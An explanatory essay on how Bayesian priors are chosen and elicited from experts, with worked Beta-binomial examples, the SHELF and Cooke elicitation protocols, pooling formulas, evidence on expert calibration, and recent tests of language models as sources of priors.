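# Whether Bayesian priors can encode real prior information, and what sensitivity analysis can do when they cannot

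## What a prior is and what it is asked to do

Bayesian statistics uses probability to describe uncertainty about unknown quantities. Before using the data at hand, the analyst specifies a probability distribution over the unknown quantities in a model, called the prior distribution, or prior. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a second distribution, the posterior. Frequentist statistics, the main rival approach, has no prior. It treats the unknown quantity as a fixed number and judges a method by how often it would go wrong if researchers repeated the study many times.

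A Bayesian conclusion depends on a prior that somebody has to choose. In medicine, that choice can affect whether a drug reaches the market. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, gives the example of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection. The main analysis of its final-stage trial used a Bayesian model to incorporate results from a mid-stage trial, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2022. According to the guidance, the prior captures the information about a quantity that existed before the study. This raises the questions of whether a probability distribution can capture such information and what an analyst can do when it cannot.

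### Twenty patients

Suppose a doctor is about to give a new drug to twenty patients and wants to learn its response rate, the share of all patients with the disease who would improve on it. The response rate, written θ, is the parameter, meaning the unknown quantity in the model. From experience with similar drugs, the doctor expects a rate of about 30% and thinks it very probable that the true rate is between 13% and 51%. The distribution Beta(6,14) matches this opinion well. We leave aside for now how to get from an opinion to a distribution.

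The Beta distributions are a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1, which makes them a natural choice for proportions. Two positive numbers, α and β, fix the shape of each curve. The height of the curve at θ, its density, is proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1)

and its mean is α/(α+β). Raising α relative to β moves the curve towards 1, and raising both together makes it narrower. *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a textbook chapter on this family, compares Beta(5,5) with Beta(20,20): both have their centre at 0.5, but the standard deviation falls from 0.151 to 0.078. With α and β both equal to 1 the curve is a flat line. The doctor's Beta(6,14) has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and 95% of its area lies between 0.13 and 0.51.

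The two numbers can also be read as counts from an imaginary earlier experiment. In 1950 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that every prior should make sense as the result of such an experiment. For a Beta prior, *Synthetic Priors* (2026) explains, the experiment has α+β trials, α of them successes. The doctor's opinion is therefore equivalent to data from twenty imagined patients, six of whom responded.

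Now the real patients take the drug, and 12 of the 20 respond. If each patient responds with probability θ, independently of the others, the probability of exactly this result is

p(y | θ) = 125,970 × θ¹² × (1−θ)⁸

where y stands for the data and 125,970 is the number of ways to pick 12 patients out of 20. With the data held fixed and θ allowed to vary, this function is the likelihood. It equals about 0.18 at a response rate of 60% and about 0.004 at a rate of 30%, so the result is some 47 times as probable under the higher rate. That comparison is all the likelihood supplies. It does not give the probability that the rate *is* 60%, and to get that the analyst needs a prior and Bayes' rule:

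p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

On the left is the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. On the right are the likelihood, the prior p(θ), and the overall probability of the data averaged over the prior, p(y). Since p(y) is the same for every θ, it only scales the curve so that the area underneath is 1. The shape comes from multiplying prior and likelihood:

θ⁵(1−θ)¹³ × θ¹²(1−θ)⁸ = θ¹⁷(1−θ)²¹

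This is the shape of Beta(18,22). The same algebra works for any Beta(α, β) prior. If y of n patients respond, the posterior is Beta(α+y, β+n−y), so updating adds the number of responders to the first parameter and the number of non-responders to the second. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior stays in the same family, and this convenience is a large part of why they use Beta distributions.

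The doctor's posterior has a mean of 0.45 and a 95% credible interval of about 0.30 to 0.60, meaning the parameter lies in that range with 95% probability under the posterior.

A colleague sees the same twenty patients but prefers not to use the doctor's experience, so starts from the flat prior Beta(1,1). The updating rule then gives Beta(13,9), with a mean of 0.59.

| Prior | Prior mean | Posterior after 12 of 20 respond | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that the rate exceeds 50% |
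|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's, Beta(6,14) | 0.30 | Beta(18,22) | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 26% |
| Flat, Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | Beta(13,9) | 0.59 | 0.38 to 0.78 | 81% |

Suppose the hospital will keep using the drug only if the probability that it helps more than half of patients is above 50%. The hospital would then keep the drug based on the colleague's analysis but drop it based on the doctor's. Both analyses use the same data and likelihood, so the difference is due entirely to the prior. The doctor's prior is equivalent to twenty imagined patients with a 30% response rate, and the trial had twenty real patients with a 60% response rate, so the posterior mean is exactly halfway between the two rates, at 45%. The flat prior is equivalent to only two imagined patients, one of whom responded, so it barely shifts the estimate from the observed 60%. The two analyses would give similar results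 with several hundred real patients, but many trials never enrol that many.

### Informative, weakly informative and flat priors

The doctor's distribution is an informative prior, which expresses substantive knowledge and is meant to influence the result. A flat prior gives equal density to every value of the parameter on a chosen scale, so a prior that is flat for the response rate is no longer flat once the analyst restates the rate as odds or log odds. A weakly informative prior falls between the two, ruling out absurd values and doing little else. *Bayesian Data Analysis*, a textbook quoted in *From Data to Wisdom* (Eduardo, 2026), describes the information in such a prior as "intentionally weaker than whatever actual prior knowledge is available".

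Absurd values of a parameter are often easier to identify than likely ones. *Prior Distributions*, a set of biostatistics course notes, uses the example of the relative risk of death in a trial, which is the risk under treatment divided by the risk under the comparison. A common default prior for the logarithm of that ratio is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Its central 95% runs from a treatment that cuts the risk of death about 300-million-fold to one that multiplies it by the same factor, although a standard deviation of 10 looks modest on the log scale. A standard deviation of 1 narrows the range of the ratio to between 0.14 and 7.1, which still includes any effect a doctor is likely to see.

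One dataset illustrates all three kinds of prior. In *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) reanalyse a survey of about 3,000 people. A published paper had concluded from this survey that beautiful parents have more daughters. The most attractive parents had a share of girls 8 percentage points higher than the rest, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But the share of girls among births is very stable, at about 48.5%, and the differences researchers have found between groups, such as by race or mother's age, are around half a point or less.

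With a flat prior on the difference, the best estimate stays at 8 points, and the probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls is 99.2%. The three statisticians' informative prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and it reduces the estimate to 0.007 points. Their weakly informative prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which allows for a difference of up to about one point, and it gives an estimate of 0.2 points, give or take 0.5. Under that prior, the probability of any positive difference is roughly 64%. Three thousand people, though a large sample for many purposes, provide little information about an effect this small, so the prior determines the answer, much as it does for the twenty patients.

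### Three jobs

Gelman and colleagues also separate the purposes for which analysts use priors, and the separation clears up a good deal of confusion.

One use of a prior is to state what is known. The doctor's Beta(6,14) expresses a view about this drug based on experience with similar ones. Ideally, according to the three statisticians, such a prior represents everything known about the problem before the measurement, and its owner should be willing to bet on it. Beta(6,14) puts the probability of a response rate above 50% at about 3%. If the doctor would refuse to offer odds of thirty to one against that outcome, Beta(6,14) doesn't represent what the doctor believes.

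A prior can also stabilise estimates. Suppose 75 patients out of 75 respond to a drug. The response rate that makes this result most probable is 100%, which implies that the drug will never fail anyone. Even the flat prior pulls the estimate back to 76/77, or 98.7%. If the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters in practice, the analyst will want to think harder about how strong that pull should be. Stabilising estimates matters more in models with hundreds of parameters and little data on each, because the raw estimates vary widely from one sample to the next. A prior used to stabilise estimates is called a regularizing prior. Analysts judge it by whether it brings estimates closer to the truth across the many data sets that might have turned up, so it doesn't have to represent what anyone believes.

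The prior's remaining role is formal. Bayes' rule needs a p(θ) to produce a posterior, so the analyst has to supply one. An analyst who cares only about the data will pick the prior that seems to affect the results least, usually a flat or very wide distribution. Gelman and colleagues describe a prior in this role as little more than a nuisance.

It makes sense to ask whether a prior matches what somebody knows only if the prior is meant to state that knowledge. Other priors are judged by their effects. A regularizing prior is poor if it produces bad estimates, and a placeholder fails if it distorts the result it was supposed to leave alone, as the flat prior did in the beautiful-parents example. A prior's purpose depends on how it is used, not on the shape of its curve, so if the colleague in the drug example offered Beta(1,1) as an honest account of knowing nothing, we could ask whether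 it was accurate. That curve gives even odds that the drug works in most patients and a 25% chance that it works in more than three-quarters of them, and few people who know anything about new drugs would bet on those terms.

A prior can also accurately represent what somebody knows and still be wrong. *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model* gives the example of a psychologist who, before Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment on obedience, puts a Beta(1,10) prior, with a mean of 9%, on the share of people who would administer the most severe electric shock on command. In the experiment, 26 of 40 participants did so, which raises the posterior mean to 53%. The prior was badly wrong about how people behave, though it may have perfectly recorded what the psychologist thought.

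A harder problem is that knowledge can fix some features of the curve and leave others open. The same chapter builds a prior for a political candidate's support from thirty earlier polls that averaged about 45%. Beta(9,11), Beta(27,33) and Beta(45,55) all have that mean. The chapter uses Beta(45,55), found by trial and error, because its spread looks most like that of the old polls. A new poll then finds 30 of 50 voters in favour. The posterior mean is 50% under the chosen prior, 52% under Beta(27,33) and 56% under Beta(9,11). The estimate therefore ranges from a tie to a comfortable lead depending on the prior's spread, which the average of the old polls does not determine.

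The information a prior is supposed to match has no agreed definition. Eduardo searched twelve standard reference books on Bayesian methods and decision-making and found that they define the prior distribution mathematically, but none defines "prior knowledge". Only one, James Berger's *Statistical Decision Theory and Bayesian Analysis* (1985), defines "prior information", as information about the parameter from sources other than the study itself.

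Statisticians disagree about what a prior is. Some see it as a report of what an expert or a field knows, and judge it by its accuracy. Others see it as an assumption like any other in the model, to be justified, checked and if necessary replaced. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) takes the second view and treats the prior and the likelihood alike.

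## How expert judgement is turned into a distribution

The doctor with twenty patients had an opinion about a drug's response rate, and Beta(6,14) matched it. Elicitation is the process of turning such an opinion into a distribution. Asking an expert for a distribution directly rarely works, because few experts think in distributions and their answers shift with the wording and order of the questions. Elicitation protocols are fixed procedures meant to limit these problems. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed one of the leading protocols, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which is a package of documents, templates and software.

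O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a SHELF workshop he ran in July 2014 for a UK Department of Health project. The department was planning for the health services of 2035. One unknown was how much the rate of long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, would change by then among people aged 85 and over.

### A SHELF workshop

Much of the work is done before the experts are asked any questions. The facilitator, who specialises in elicitation rather than the subject, recruits four to eight experts, usually enough to cover the range of opinion in a field. The choice depends partly on whether they are willing to listen. An eminent specialist with immovable views may contribute more through written comments, and someone who would defer to another expert adds little. The 2014 panel had five members, including an epidemiologist, a director of public health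 and a statistician who modelled chronic disease.

Before the meeting, the organisers compile the relevant evidence in a dossier, and the experts read it and add what is missing. People tend to judge by what comes easily to mind, such as recent findings or their own, and the dossier reminds them of the other evidence. The experts also train in judging probabilities, practise on another example, and agree on an exact definition of the quantity so that they all answer the same question. In 2014 the preparation took all morning, and work on the over-85s began at 14:15.

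Each expert first privately writes down a plausible range, wide enough that they would be very surprised if the true value fell outside it. The facilitator then asks them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside the range. An expert who would believe the report should widen the range. Starting with the extremes counters overconfidence, because people who start with a best guess tend to move too little away from it. The expert then gives the median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below. Next, they give a lower quartile, which splits the values below the median into two equally likely parts, and an upper quartile, which does the same above it. For the drug, the doctor might give a plausible range of 10% to 60%, a median of 29%, and quartiles of 23% and 36%.

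All these numbers come from the expert by design, because a number in the question pulls the answer towards it. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people on his training courses how probable it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how probable it was that it had counted more than 2 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities to both, on average.

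### Three answers and the rest of the curve

The analyst now picks a family of curves and looks for the member that comes closest to the answers. Software usually does this by least squares. If F(x) is the probability that a curve puts below x, the program searches for the α and β that minimise

[F(0.23) − 0.25]² + [F(0.29) − 0.50]² + [F(0.36) − 0.75]²

Beta(6,14) puts 26%, 49% and 73% of its probability below the three values, which is close enough given that the answers were rounded. The exact best fit is slightly narrower, near Beta(6.7, 15.8), and carries as much information as 22 to 23 imagined patients. If the doctor had said 37% instead of 36% for the upper quartile, that number would fall by about three, to just under 20.

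The choice of family matters more. Suppose the analyst prefers a curve with heavier tails, meaning that its far ends fall away more slowly. A common choice is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. To keep the response rate between 0 and 1, the analyst places this curve on the log-odds scale, ln(θ/(1−θ)), where the doctor's quartiles become −1.21 and −0.58. A t curve centred at −0.89 with a scale of 0.414 has these quartiles, and its centre corresponds to a response rate of 29%, which matches the doctor's median.

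| Curve | Below 23% | Below 29% | Below 36% | Central 95% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(6,14) | 26% | 49% | 73% | 13% to 51% | 0.3% |
| Student's t on log odds | 25% | 50% | 75% | 10% to 60% | 2.6% |

The two curves agree on everything the doctor said but differ more than eightfold on the chance that the drug works in over 60% of patients. Even the plausible range can't distinguish them, because that result would be very surprising under both, with a probability of 0.3% under one and 2.6% under the other. The doctor gave only a few numbers, so the rest of the curve depends on the family of distributions the analyst chose. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Knowledge Elicitation*, a review of the field, also note that the analyst chooses the family rather than eliciting it. They add that the tails are the least reliable part of an elicited prior, because people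 find tiny probabilities hard to estimate.

An obvious way to pin down the tail is to ask for a 95% range. The doctor did say at the outset that the rate very probably lay between 13% and 51%, which fits the beta curve better. But experts answer such questions badly, and O'Hagan doubts that their answers carry much information. He asked course participants to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport, which takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others gave a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. This was a single small sample, but it suggests that people take both phrases to mean "very likely".

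The facilitator can instead work out what a curve implies and show it to the expert. Beta(6,14) gives odds of roughly 325 to 1 against a response rate above 60%. If the doctor finds that too confident, the analyst tries another family of distributions, or the doctor changes an answer. In the 2014 workshop, the first curve, a Student's t, failed this check because it was symmetrical, unlike the experts' judgements. A lognormal curve that started at −2% replaced it. O'Hagan pointed out that the new curve gave zero probability to any fall of more than 2% in the rate of illness, and the experts decided that this was acceptable.

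### Combining several experts

The five experts in 2014 began with very different curves. Under SHELF, the facilitator then reveals the curves and the group discusses why they differ, referring to the dossier. Full agreement is unlikely, and a forced compromise would represent nobody's opinion. The experts are therefore asked what an imaginary "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing all the judgements and hearing the whole discussion. In O'Hagan's experience, groups have always managed to agree on an answer.

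Discussion can lead experts to defer to senior members or become overconfident. The 2014 group put the probability of a rise above 4% at 0.2, although only one of the five had privately put it below 0.25. O'Hagan reports that he questioned this and the experts had reasons, but nobody recorded them, so readers can't judge them. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a task-force report on health decisions, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) warn that methods aimed at consensus may produce distributions that are too narrow.

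Roger Cooke's Classical Model, published in 1991, keeps the experts apart and weights them by their performance on a test. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the procedure. Alongside the quantity of interest, the experts judge a set of seed questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each one they usually state the 5%, 50% and 95% points of their distribution. These points mark off four bins, which should catch the true values 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With N seed questions, the analyst compares the share of true values in each bin, s, with the share p that should be there:

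T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

T is zero when the shares match exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With twenty seed questions, an expert whose bins contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values scores 1. If the counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, a fifth of the true values fall outside the expert's ranges when only a tenth should, but the score is still 0.62. If they are 4, 6, 6 and 4, the score falls to 0.006.

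A second score measures information, and it is higher for narrower distributions. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the combined distribution score best on the seed questions. Narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration. If the expert who scored 0.006 for calibration is twice as informative as the one who scored 1, the first expert still gets only about 1% of the weight.

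The test has too few seed questions to detect small differences in calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. Seed questions also tend to share causes, for example when they concern the same economic indicator in several regions. One unexpected shock then pushes many true values into the same bins for every expert, which makes well-calibrated experts look poorly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts in a test that should reject 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

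Soares and colleagues found little or no empirical evidence for preferring one protocol to another. Williams and colleagues compared SHELF, Cooke's weights and equal weights on one panel of experts helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three methods did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best, but this was a single elicitation.

### Averaging or multiplying

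If the experts don't reach a consensus, somebody has to choose a formula for merging their curves. Suppose a second doctor is as optimistic as the first is cautious, with a prior of Beta(14,6) and a mean of 70%. Each doctor assigns a 16% probability to the response rate being between 40% and 60%.

The simplest formula is a weighted average of the densities, f(θ) = w₁f₁(θ) + w₂f₂(θ). With equal weights this produces a curve with two peaks, and the probability of a rate between 40% and 60% stays at 16%. The alternative is to multiply the densities after raising each to the power of its weight:

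f(θ) = k × f₁(θ)^w₁ × f₂(θ)^w₂

where k scales the area to 1. This is a geometric mean, and statisticians call it logarithmic pooling. For two beta curves with equal weights it averages the parameters, so the result is Beta(10,10), which gives 63% to the middle range that both doctors thought unlikely. Williams and colleagues chose averaging partly for this reason. They also note that under multiplication a single expert who gives a value zero probability vetoes it for the whole group.

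Multiplying the doctors' priors with a geometric mean has an advantage over averaging them, because the analyst can pool before or after updating on data and get the same result. Suppose 12 of 20 patients respond. With the geometric mean, both orders give Beta(22,18), which has a mean of 55%. With averaging, updating first gives a mean of 55% and pooling first gives 62%, because the second doctor predicted the result better and Bayes' rule gives that doctor's opinion 84% of the weight. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that getting the same result in either order depends on weights that sum to one. If the analyst multiplies the two densities without weights, updating first counts the twenty patients twice.

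A different advantage of averaging is that an outcome's pooled probability does not depend on how the other outcomes are grouped. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which one expert assigns three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another assigns them 75%, 5% and 20%. The geometric mean gives the first outcome 75%. If the second and third outcomes are merged, that falls to 68%, even though neither expert has changed their mind about the first outcome. The plain average is 67.5% in both cases. O'Hagan cites a 1985 result by Simon French showing that no fixed formula can meet both of two reasonable consistency requirements.

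### Parameters that nobody can judge directly

A response rate is easy to ask doctors about because they have watched patients respond, but most models also contain parameters that nobody has observed. For example, a coefficient in a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, is the change in log odds for a one-unit rise in one predictor while the others stay fixed. Its meaning changes whenever the analyst adds or drops another predictor.

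Variances are no easier for experts to judge. Suppose a model describes the differences in response rates between hospitals by a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Few doctors could say whether 0.5 is reasonable. But if the typical hospital has a rate of 30%, a standard deviation of 0.5 puts 95% of hospitals between about 14% and 53%, and a doctor may well have a view on that range.

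An expert's judgements about correlations can contradict each other. In one SHELF method, the expert gives, for each pair of quantities, the probability that both fall on the same side of their medians. Suppose an expert says 80% for A and B, 80% for A and C, and 50% for B and C. B and C can be on opposite sides only if one of them is on the opposite side from A, which happens at most 20% + 20% = 40% of the time. B and C must therefore be on the same side at least 60% of the time, which contradicts the expert's 50%. The number of judgements also grows quickly. By Mikkola and colleagues' formula, a standard method needs 55 variances and covariances for ten parameters and 5,050 for a hundred. O'Hagan considers such methods unreliable beyond four or five dependent quantities.

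Sometimes the analyst can avoid the problem by splitting the quantity into parts. In one case, the government wanted the total number of long-term conditions among the over-85s in 2035. That total is the 2012 rate multiplied by the change in the rate and by the future population. The team treated these three parts as independent and had good data on two of them, so it needed experts only for the change in the rate.

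### Asking about outcomes instead

A more general solution is to ask the expert about things they could observe, then solve for a prior whose predictions match the answers. These predictions form the prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of data that the prior and model together imply.

Ask the doctor how likely the next patient is to respond, and suppose the answer is 30%. That fixes the mean of the prior but, like the average of the old polls, leaves its width open. A question about a group does better. If the doctor knew that the rate was 30%, the number of responders among twenty patients would have a variance of 4.2. Uncertainty about the rate spreads the forecast out, and under a beta prior the variance becomes

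20 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1 + 19/(α+β+1))

If the doctor's answers imply an average of six responders and a variance of 8, then α+β is 20 and the prior is Beta(6,14).

Larger models have no such formula, so recent software uses simulation instead. One example is the Python package *elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025). The user specifies the model and an initial guess at the prior's hyperparameters, the numbers that set its shape, such as α and β for a beta distribution. The program draws parameters from this prior, simulates data, and computes the same summaries that the expert gave, such as quartiles of the outcome. It then adjusts the hyperparameters to reduce the weighted sum of differences between the simulated summaries and the expert's, and repeats the process hundreds of times.

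In the toy example, the model predicts an outcome in three groups. It has four parameters: an intercept, two differences between groups, and the standard deviation of individual outcomes around their group's mean. The "expert" gives quartiles for the outcome in each group and for R², the share of the variation that the groups explain. R² is included because uncertainty about a group's mean and variation between individuals can't be separated using answers about single outcomes. If someone expects an outcome to vary with a standard deviation of 10, that could reflect a standard deviation of 8 for the group's mean and 6 for individuals around it, or the reverse, since 8² + 6² = 100 in both cases.

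Bockting and Bürkner fitted these twelve answers twice. In the first fit, they required a normal prior for each coefficient and half of a normal curve for the standard deviation, and five runs from different starting points gave nearly the same priors. In the second, they used a neural network to fit the shape of the joint prior freely. The simulated answers again matched the expert's, but the widths of the priors varied considerably from run to run. The answers had not determined the widths, and much of the agreement in the first fit came from the assumed shapes. The two response-rate curves showed the same problem, but it is harder to see in four dimensions.

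Bockting and Bürkner argue that many priors usually fit an expert's answers equally well. They advise running the search for a prior several times and showing the resulting priors to the expert. If some look implausible, the analyst needs to ask more questions; otherwise, the analyst can pick one prior or average them.

### Why analysts seldom do it

Applied researchers often use expert opinion but seldom elicit it carefully. Soares and colleagues describe a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England. Experts had supplied figures for 23 of them, but only four submissions gave specific details of the elicitation method.

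Mikkola and colleagues suggest three main reasons why elicitation hasn't become part of everyday Bayesian modelling. Most methods work only for particular models and handle large numbers of parameters poorly. The software is separate from the programs analysts use, so someone building a model in Stan, a popular language for Bayesian models, can't open an elicitation tool for it there. The field also has no prominent success to attract the money and users it needs to build tools that might produce one. This is the reviewers' own assessment, based on the literature and their contact with users, and they say that direct evidence doesn't support every part of it. They also accept that elicitation is sometimes not worth the effort, for instance when a simple model has plenty of data.

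The review first circulated in 2021, and several tools have appeared since. Bockting and Bürkner list PreliZ, a Python toolbox for exploring priors and their predictions, and pbbo, an R package that searches for priors that match stated predictions. *LLM-Prior* (2025) proposes using a language model to generate priors from written context and combining them by logarithmic pooling. Version 4 of SHELF added a template for quantities that depend on one another, and its R package reached version 1.13.0 in April 2026. The elicito package comes closest to the general method that Mikkola and colleagues wanted, because users can supply almost any model. But they have to write it in Python for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and Bockting and Bürkner describe the package as still relatively technical.

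## How accurate elicited priors turn out to be

Nobody can check directly whether Beta(6,14) matches what the doctor believes. In *Expert Elicitation*, a review of Cooke's Classical Model, Colson and Cooke (2018) repeat O'Hagan and his co-authors' 2006 point that elicitation is the only way to find out what an expert believes, so there is no independent record to compare the result with. Researchers instead check whether the stated ranges contain the truth as often as they should, whether different experts give similar distributions, and whether estimates improve when an elicited prior replaces a default one.

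An elicited prior may not match what the expert thinks, even if it is well calibrated, agrees with other experts' priors or improves estimates. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can give 90% ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time, by making nine out of ten so wide that they must contain it and choosing an impossible range for the tenth. Experts who read the same literature may agree and all be wrong. A prior can improve estimates just by pulling noisy ones towards zero, even if it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs.

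Failures are also hard to interpret. A blog post co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern calls overly narrow ranges one of the most robust findings in research on judgement, but questions the usual interpretation that people are overconfident. People may instead be trying to give useful answers, and a range that is almost certain to be right is often too wide to be useful.

Calibration and the Brier score, two reasonable measures of forecast quality, can also disagree. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, imagine two forecasters who each give 1,000 probabilities of rain, using ten values from 5% to 95% a hundred times each. One is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 45 of the hundred days given a 45% chance. The other is far too cautious, and it rains on only one of the hundred days given 45% and on 99 of the hundred given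 55%. The Brier score is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. It is 0.34 for the calibrated forecaster and 0.18 for the cautious one, who is much better at distinguishing rainy days from dry ones despite giving poorly calibrated probabilities.

### Experts' ranges and the truth

Ten seed questions can expose only large faults in an expert's 90% ranges. Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert would miss three or more of the ten true values 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time.

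Experts are often badly calibrated. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered seed questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5% threshold. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reports that 140 passed. Colson and Cooke had earlier analysed 33 of these studies and found that about a third of the experts scored below 0.0001. In about a fifth of the studies, nobody passed.

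The test may cause some of the failures. In Calleo's simulations, many well-calibrated experts failed when the seed questions had shared causes. But scores below 0.0001 are harder to explain that way, and the raw answers also suggest poor calibration. Nane and Cooke plotted where the true values fell in 6,761 expert distributions and found them concentrated at the extreme ends.

In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. A count from the full published results shows that their 90% ranges contained the true value between 54% and 60% of the time, depending on how values on the boundary are treated. One expert's ranges contained at least 14 of the 16 true values, and another's contained at most four. On one question, the true value was at or above the 95th percentile given by 18 of the 20 experts. Recruiting more people with the same background would probably not have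 helped there.

Experts' reputations are a poor guide to which experts will do well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication record but not performance on the test.

### What pooling and weighting add

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two flaws in early tests of Cooke's performance weights. The tests scored the pooled distribution with the same formula that had set the weights, and on the same questions.

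Cooke and colleagues addressed the second flaw by using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. The score was still calibration multiplied by information, and the gain came from information. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Performance weighting therefore made the distributions narrower but slightly worsened their calibration.

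An equally weighted pool can be well calibrated even when most of its members are not. Averaging the densities keeps every expert's range in the result, so overconfident experts who disagree produce a suitably wide curve. Averaging the endpoints of their ranges instead keeps the result narrow. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts considered very unlikely. Cooke found that pools made by averaging endpoints failed the calibration test in 28 of the 49 studies, compared with two for equally weighted densities and three for performance weights.

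Other formulas may do as well as Cooke's. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested a different pooling method on 45 studies from his group's older database. The probability that this method did better on average was 99.9% against equal weights, but only 66% against Cooke's performance weights.

Colson and Cooke describe a study in which nine experts estimated the damage from invasive species in the Great Lakes. The experts also answered 13 seed questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water use, which were later checked against government reports. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Performance weighting gave seven of the nine experts zero weight. Weighting all nine equally produced similar median estimates of the damage, but the ranges were 34% wider on average.

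Medians can also be badly wrong. In another study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Cooke and colleagues found a similar pattern across the 49 studies. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as those from the median of an equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times as large as those from the median of a performance-weighted pool. Asking for whole distributions therefore improved even the single best guess. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that errors in experts' point forecasts have very heavy tails, so a few are enormous and averaging may not cancel them.

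### Whether disagreement changes the conclusion

Differences between experts' priors matter in practice if they change the result of the analysis. In *Expert Agreement in Prior Elicitation and its Effects on Bayesian Inference*, Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2021) examined whether they change the Bayes factor, which compares two models by how probable the data are under each, averaged over that model's prior. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data were ten times as probable under one model as under the other.

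Researchers asked six psychologists from different fields what effect sizes were plausible for small-to-medium effects in their field. Four of the resulting priors were very similar. One expert expected much smaller effects, and another was more certain than the rest. The researchers then reanalysed 1,710 published studies with each elicited prior and with common default priors.

They measured sensitivity in three ways. First, they checked whether changing the prior moved the Bayes factor across 1, so that the evidence favoured the other model. This was rare. They also checked whether it crossed 10 or 1/10, the usual cut-offs for strong evidence, which was slightly more common but still unusual. Finally, they compared the Bayes factors directly, and these could differ by thousands even with moderate sample sizes. Such a gap often makes no practical difference, because Bayes factors of 5,000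 and 8,000 are both overwhelming evidence.

The result is reassuring about disagreement among these six experts, but the study's design favoured agreement. The question already specified small-to-medium effects, and each expert described a whole field rather than the particular experiment under analysis. Two doctors who expect response rates of 30% and 70% disagree far more than most of these psychologists did.

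### Language models as experts

Language models make it easy to test whether elicited priors improve estimates, because researchers can collect hundreds of priors for quantities whose values they already know. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six models for distributions over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. It generated the conditions at random from public data, so the answers were unlikely to have been published.

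Renda and colleagues compared priors elicited from language models with estimates from small samples. On health statistics, the prior from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than an estimate from five sampled people 74% of the time, but closer than an estimate from thirty people only 38% of the time. On salary statistics, it was usually less accurate than an estimate from just five job adverts. But combining the salary priors with data gave a better estimate than combining a flat prior with the same data about 70% of the time, whether the data came from five adverts or thirty. The models' stated confidence was a good guide to their accuracy on health statistics but was unreliable elsewhere.

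In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 400 questions about population statistics and requested a 95% range for each answer. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning did not consistently help. The models' central estimates were also too low on the health questions, where their median answer was 18% and the true median was 40%.

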